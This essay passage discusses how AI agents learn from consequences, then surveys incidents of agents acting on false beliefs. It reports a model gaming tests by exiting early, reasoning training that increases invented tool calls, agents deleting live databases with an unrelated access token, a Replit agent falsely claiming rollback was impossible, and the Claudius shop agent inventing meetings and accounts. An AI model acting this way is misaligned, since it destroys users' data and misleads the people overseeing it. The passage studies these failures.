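| Getting help that it doesn't mention | 91.0% | 77.5% |
| Comparing objects, such as to find the heaviest cup | 55.7% | 77.8% |
| Combining tools, comparison and teamwork | 53.0% | 32.0% |

Opus noticed that it needed a tool or a partner almost as reliably as it followed a direct command. It was much worse at comparing objects, which the older GPT-4o did fairly well. Wang and colleagues did not test any GPT-6 generation models, so the remaining gap may have narrowed since.

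Giving a model the relevant information didn't always help. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a complete description of the environment, its success at finding tools rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, because it no longer had to search, but its success at recognising that it needed a partner fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. They think the extra details obscured the one that mattered, such as the weight of a table. Trying and failing to lift the table would have drawn the agent's attention to the weight.

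They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to copy successful runs by the 72B model. It improved from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on tasks that needed unrequested help. The larger model had full knowledge of the environment when it produced those runs. This may be why copying them taught so little about limits, since a run with no failed lifts has few examples of finding out that something is too heavy.

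### From text games to the agent's own mistakes

The idea of learning from consequences predates today's language models. In 2015, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay trained a small network to play text games. One game told the player that they were hungry, and the network earned a reward if it found the kitchen and ate. It started with no knowledge of English, but the vectors it learned for words connected with the same room ended up close together. What it learned also helped it play a second game with the rooms rearranged.

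In *What's my model inside of?*, Tamari (2023) put such environments at the center of the debate about grounding. He reversed a remark by Wittgenstein: "The limits of my environments mean the limits of my language (models)." He thought researchers had concentrated on models and neglected the environments in which they train and test them. Agents that train on working software now have richer environments than those text games.

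Reinforcement learning can work without language. In an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, the best system was a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The network learned from experience which actions were likely to change the picture. It scored higher than any leading language model did on the full set of games in March, though the two sets of games differed.

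Because rewards are often rare and some environments provide none, Kai Zhang and colleagues (*Agent Learning via Early Experience*, 2025) used the results of actions as training material. At points in an expert's run, they had a language model try actions of its own and recorded what each one led to. They then trained the model to predict those results, or to explain why the expert's action had worked better. Across eight environments, both methods generally worked better than only copying the expert, and they also helped in settings that differed from those in training. The Qwen model might have learned when to ask for help if it had tried to lift heavy tables during its training, but nobody has tested this on GroundAct.

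### Is text only what people say?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that training on human data can make a system competent in many fields but can't take it far beyond what people already know. They propose that agents instead learn over long periods from what happens when they act. An agent's rewards should come from those consequences, such as an exam result or a heart rate, rather than from someone's advance judgment of whether an action looks good. Otherwise, the agent may only repeat existing human knowledge. Their example of learning from consequences is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

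Sutton went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, so its training supplies no ground truth for judging whether it said the right thing in a conversation. Patel suggested that imitating people might still give a model a useful start for learning from experience. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at the truth, and that such a guess makes no sense without some truth to compare it with.

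Pretraining compares every prediction with the text that actually followed, and that text often depends on facts. A model that predicts a log of stock counts and deliveries will do better if it keeps track of the stock, much as Othello-GPT predicted moves better by keeping track of the board. The predictions therefore have a ground truth, but it is a truth about text. Pretraining never compares a sentence about hinges with any hinges, so the text is only as good a guide to the world as its writers were.

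Patel's suggestion has also held up well. Astra and Fable learned a lot from human text before they faced these games, and they use it to form hypotheses worth testing. Silver and Sutton's own example also began with human proofs. Sutton could still fairly object that most agents lose what they discover in an ARC game when the session ends, whereas an animal keeps learning all its life. But that objection doesn't support the stronger claim that a system pretrained on text has no truth to learn from.

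### Rewards that select the wrong thing

Learning from consequences works only if the reward depends on the right ones. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a model that OpenAI was training to write programs that passed a set of tests. The model found that it could make a program exit early, with a code that signalled success, before all the tests had run. That signal was a real consequence of the model's action, and the developers had chosen to reward it, so the model learned to produce it without writing a working program.

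Silver and Sutton anticipate this problem and propose that people set the overall goal while the system adjusts its rewards when users show signs of concern. This would help less with the warning that goes off only at exactly 50 hinges than with a stock program that plainly didn't work, because the manager would have no reason to complain until stock skipped past 50. Training an agent's confidence on the outcomes of its tasks, as Hathidara did, has the same problem if those outcomes are recorded incorrectly.

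Training can also change behaviour that it does not reward. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues gave models requests for which they had no tool, or only irrelevant ones, and counted how often they invented a tool call. As reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning, the model solved more problems but also invented more calls. This happened even when the training used only mathematics problems without tools. Training the model to prefer honest answers reduced the number of invented calls but also made it less useful.

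Models seem able to get better at reasoning without inventing more tools. Up to April 2026, Anthropic's models improved on requests for unavailable tools while also becoming much better at reasoning. Those results come from a different test, and the developers were working on the problem, so they are compatible with the finding that reasoning training by itself makes models invent more tools.

### Which results bear on reference?

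Most of these results concern skill. The 100% score shows that an agent can learn what the keys do, and the GroundAct results show how often agents detect that a spool is too heavy. Neither result depends on whether the agent's words refer to anything. The image-processing network learned what some of its actions did without having any words.

Astra's "P" is more interesting because Astra invented the name, and invented names were a difficulty for the view that an agent's words inherit their reference from people. Astra's own actions tie "P" to a block in the game. If it presses the left key and a block other than the one it labelled "P" moves, it has mislabelled the player, and the next grid gives it a reason to correct the label. Harnad's castaway learned about mushrooms in a similar way. Harnad would probably call the game a toy and object that the grid reaches the model as a list of numbers,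 but that objection is no stronger here than it was for files.

Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that a model's states get their content from a history of selection. If so, training affects what those states refer to as well as how skilled the model is. Rewarding a program that passes its tests by exiting early has the same flaw as rewarding an agent for repeating an out-of-date stock record. If training keeps rewarding such programs, it favours states that track passing the tests, even when the program doesn't work. A bad reward could therefore make the model's states refer to the wrong thing, as well as making the model unreliable.

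What an agent learns also depends on its training environment. The kitchen in Narasimhan and colleagues' game was a location in a program, so the reward favoured states that tracked that location, not kitchens in houses. Training an agent in a simulated warehouse would likewise select states that track simulated stock. If nobody had programmed the simulated drivers to take hinges without logging them, the agent could not learn to expect this by practising there.

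## What happens when an agent acts on a false belief?

If the warehouse agent wrongly reports 212 hinges, the manager can correct the figure before it does any harm. Once the agent acts on the figure, though, its next observations depend partly on that action. Several published accounts of agents working on real systems describe how one mistake led to others, but they contain much less evidence of how often this happens.

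### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, a product manager called Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It's unclear what the command returned. The agent later guessed that it had "likely failed silently".

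The agent then moved the files. Because the destination folder didn't exist, each move renamed the file to the name the folder should have had. Each file overwrote the one before it, so only the last survived, according to Slashdot's summary of a Mashable article.

Renaming a file is a normal operation, so the moves probably reported success. The agent believed the folder existed, so it would have taken each success to mean that another file was safely stored. The error became apparent when Gupta couldn't find the folder, and after several failed searches the agent told him that it had lost his data. If it had listed the new folder's contents before moving anything, it would have discovered the problem before any files were lost.

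### A belief that the agent made false

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases and records what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer.

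1. Without the state file, Terraform treated his existing systems as if they didn't exist and began building new ones. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it. When he asked why this was happening, the agent correctly explained the cause.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and it began doing so through Amazon's own command-line tool.
3. Grigorev copied over his old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one.
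4. The agent then said that it couldn't finish the deletion the way it had been going. It switched to a command that removes everything in the state file, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates.
5. The command succeeded. It deleted the database and servers behind a separate course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work.

The agent believed the state file covered only the duplicates. This was true until the agent's own action in step 3 made it false. Its reasoning in step 4 would have been sound with the earlier file. The agent couldn't have detected the mistake from the success message in step 5, because the command would have reported success whichever systems it had removed.

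Grigorev believed the same thing and let the command run. He discovered the mistake when he found the course platform down. Amazon restored the database 24 hours later. He blames himself, partly because the agent had advised him to keep the two sites' systems separate and he had refused, to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

The live systems disappeared because the old file was restored. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop, but the missing file explains only the duplicates. Terraform can list what a deletion command would remove without running it, and the course database would have been on that list.

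### What a deletion reaches, and whether it can be undone

In April 2026, another agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token from an unrelated file to delete the volume, which held the live database.

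Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had received any information about how far the deletion would reach. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. He treats this as a confession, but the agent may never have considered the deletion's reach when it acted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and allows for both possibilities. He says that agents often don't distinguish test systems from live ones, or have a wrong idea of the difference.

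The agent could have looked up what the volume was for, but only before deleting it. Railway's interface carried out deletion requests immediately and offered no way to undo them. Crane initially had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all the data, and it now holds deletions for 48 hours.

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an entrepreneur, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. It then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The agent probably hadn't tried a rollback, since it worked when Lemkin tried it, according to his posts in the AI Incident Database. The agent could have checked, because what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, says that a rollback includes "any database changes".

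Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a more trusting user would have given up on recovering data that still existed.

### The shopkeeper's false memories

An agent can also act on events that never happened. In early 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented.

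On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking. No tool had returned such a conversation, and nobody called Sarah worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, but the promise to deliver products is consistent with the claim about the signing, since both imply that Claudius had a body.

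Employees noticed each time. Claudius stopped claiming to be a person only after its notes described a meeting in which Anthropic's security team supposedly explained that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, so Claudius stopped because of another false belief.

The false note was itself a risk because Claudius relied on notes to remember what had happened, as the shop's full history was too long for the model to read. An agent that writes down an imaginary meeting will later read about it alongside real ones, and may treat the note as evidence that the meeting happened.

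Claudius also agreed with corrections but did not follow them for long. An employee questioned its staff discount, since nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Behavior like this fails the third inferentialist test, which requires contrary evidence to change what the agent does later.

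Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which the shop did better. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had to check prices and delivery times with research tools before answering a request. Its quotes became more realistic, and the shop rarely ended a week at a loss. Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes. But it also gave Claudius better tools, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so it's hard to say how much the checks contributed.

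Adding a second agent as Claudius's manager helped less. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions months later at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

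### Which checks would have helped?

Most of these errors were open to a simple check, but the check often had to come before the action.

| Case | What could have exposed the error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Looking for the new folder | After creating it, before moving files |
| Claude Code with Terraform | Listing what the command would remove | Before running it |
| PocketOS | Looking up what the volume was for | Before deleting it |
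| Replit | Trying the rollback or reading about it | After the deletion |
| Claudius's payment account | Comparing it with the shop's real account | Before giving it to customers |

Checking afterwards works well when a program crashes, because the agent can still fix it. After an immediate deletion, the agent may get an accurate result but learn only that the data are gone. An agent therefore needs to look for evidence against its plan before taking a step it can't undo, even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

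An agent can also check the wrong thing. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files without touching the originals. The test folder contained 614 pointers to his working files. The agent mistook them for ordinary folders, followed them while cleaning up, and deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The story is based on a Reddit post that is no longer online. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that Git, the developer's version-tracking program, could still list thousands of the files' names but had lost their contents. An agent that checked only the list of names might have concluded that the files were safe.

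Other errors are ones an agent can't detect with its tools. In the first phase of the shop, Claudius's email tool didn't send real emails, and Andon Labs posed as the wholesalers without telling it. If Claudius believed they were independent businesses, every reply would have supported that belief. It did discover some of the pretence, such as that it was talking to customers through Slack, when it had been told it was using email. But it couldn't have found out who wrote a wholesaler's reply by reading the reply more carefully.

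Sometimes an agent can find out that its belief is false only by asking people. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon Labs' account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. A supplier's confirmation would have shown that the eggs were coming, but not that nobody could cook them. When the staff explained the problem, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

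### Noticing a mistake and undoing it

Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent "tends to keep going". The Gemini agent kept going, but so would a person who hadn't realised anything was wrong. Some agents do stop. After deleting the 48,218 files, Claude Code told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. Futurism describes a similar case from early 2026, in which an agent running Claude Cowork deleted a folder of family photos that its script had treated as a separate, empty folder. The agent then told the user, apparently unprompted, that it had made a mistake.

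Agents can also correct their statements. Claw Times, relaying an NBC News report from April 2026, describes another shop agent that told a journalist it had ordered tea from a particular supplier. Minutes later, the agent emailed to say that the shop didn't sell tea and that it didn't know why it had claimed to have ordered some.

In the two deletion cases, the agents recognised their errors only after the damage. The Replit agent, by contrast, could have helped to undo the damage but said that nobody could. The people involved responded mainly by making mistakes harder to commit or easier to reverse. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Railway's 48-hour delay makes a prompt admission like Claude Code's much more useful, although it doesn't make an agent's beliefs more accurate.

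Incident reports also leave out most successful repairs. If an agent sees that a folder is missing, creates it and moves the files, the repair is unlikely to be reported. But such repairs are probably common. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would finish without an error in only 13% of attempts. Since current agents often finish tasks of this length, they must make mistakes less often than this, make many that don't matter, or repair many of the ones that matter.

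Incidents alone can't show how often agents fail to repair their mistakes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that agents completed safely. The developer who lost 48,218 files had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs, and the first ten went well. One in eleven would be a poor estimate of the failure rate because his story became news only when the last job failed.

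Researchers could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of ordinary sessions and looking for every point at which an agent acted on something false. They could then count how often the agent noticed before anyone told it and how often it reversed the effects. Lyu and colleagues did part of this in their robot experiments, where they compared agents' verdicts with what had really happened. But the agents gave those verdicts at the end of each attempt, so the comparison doesn't show how many mistakes they had already found and repaired.
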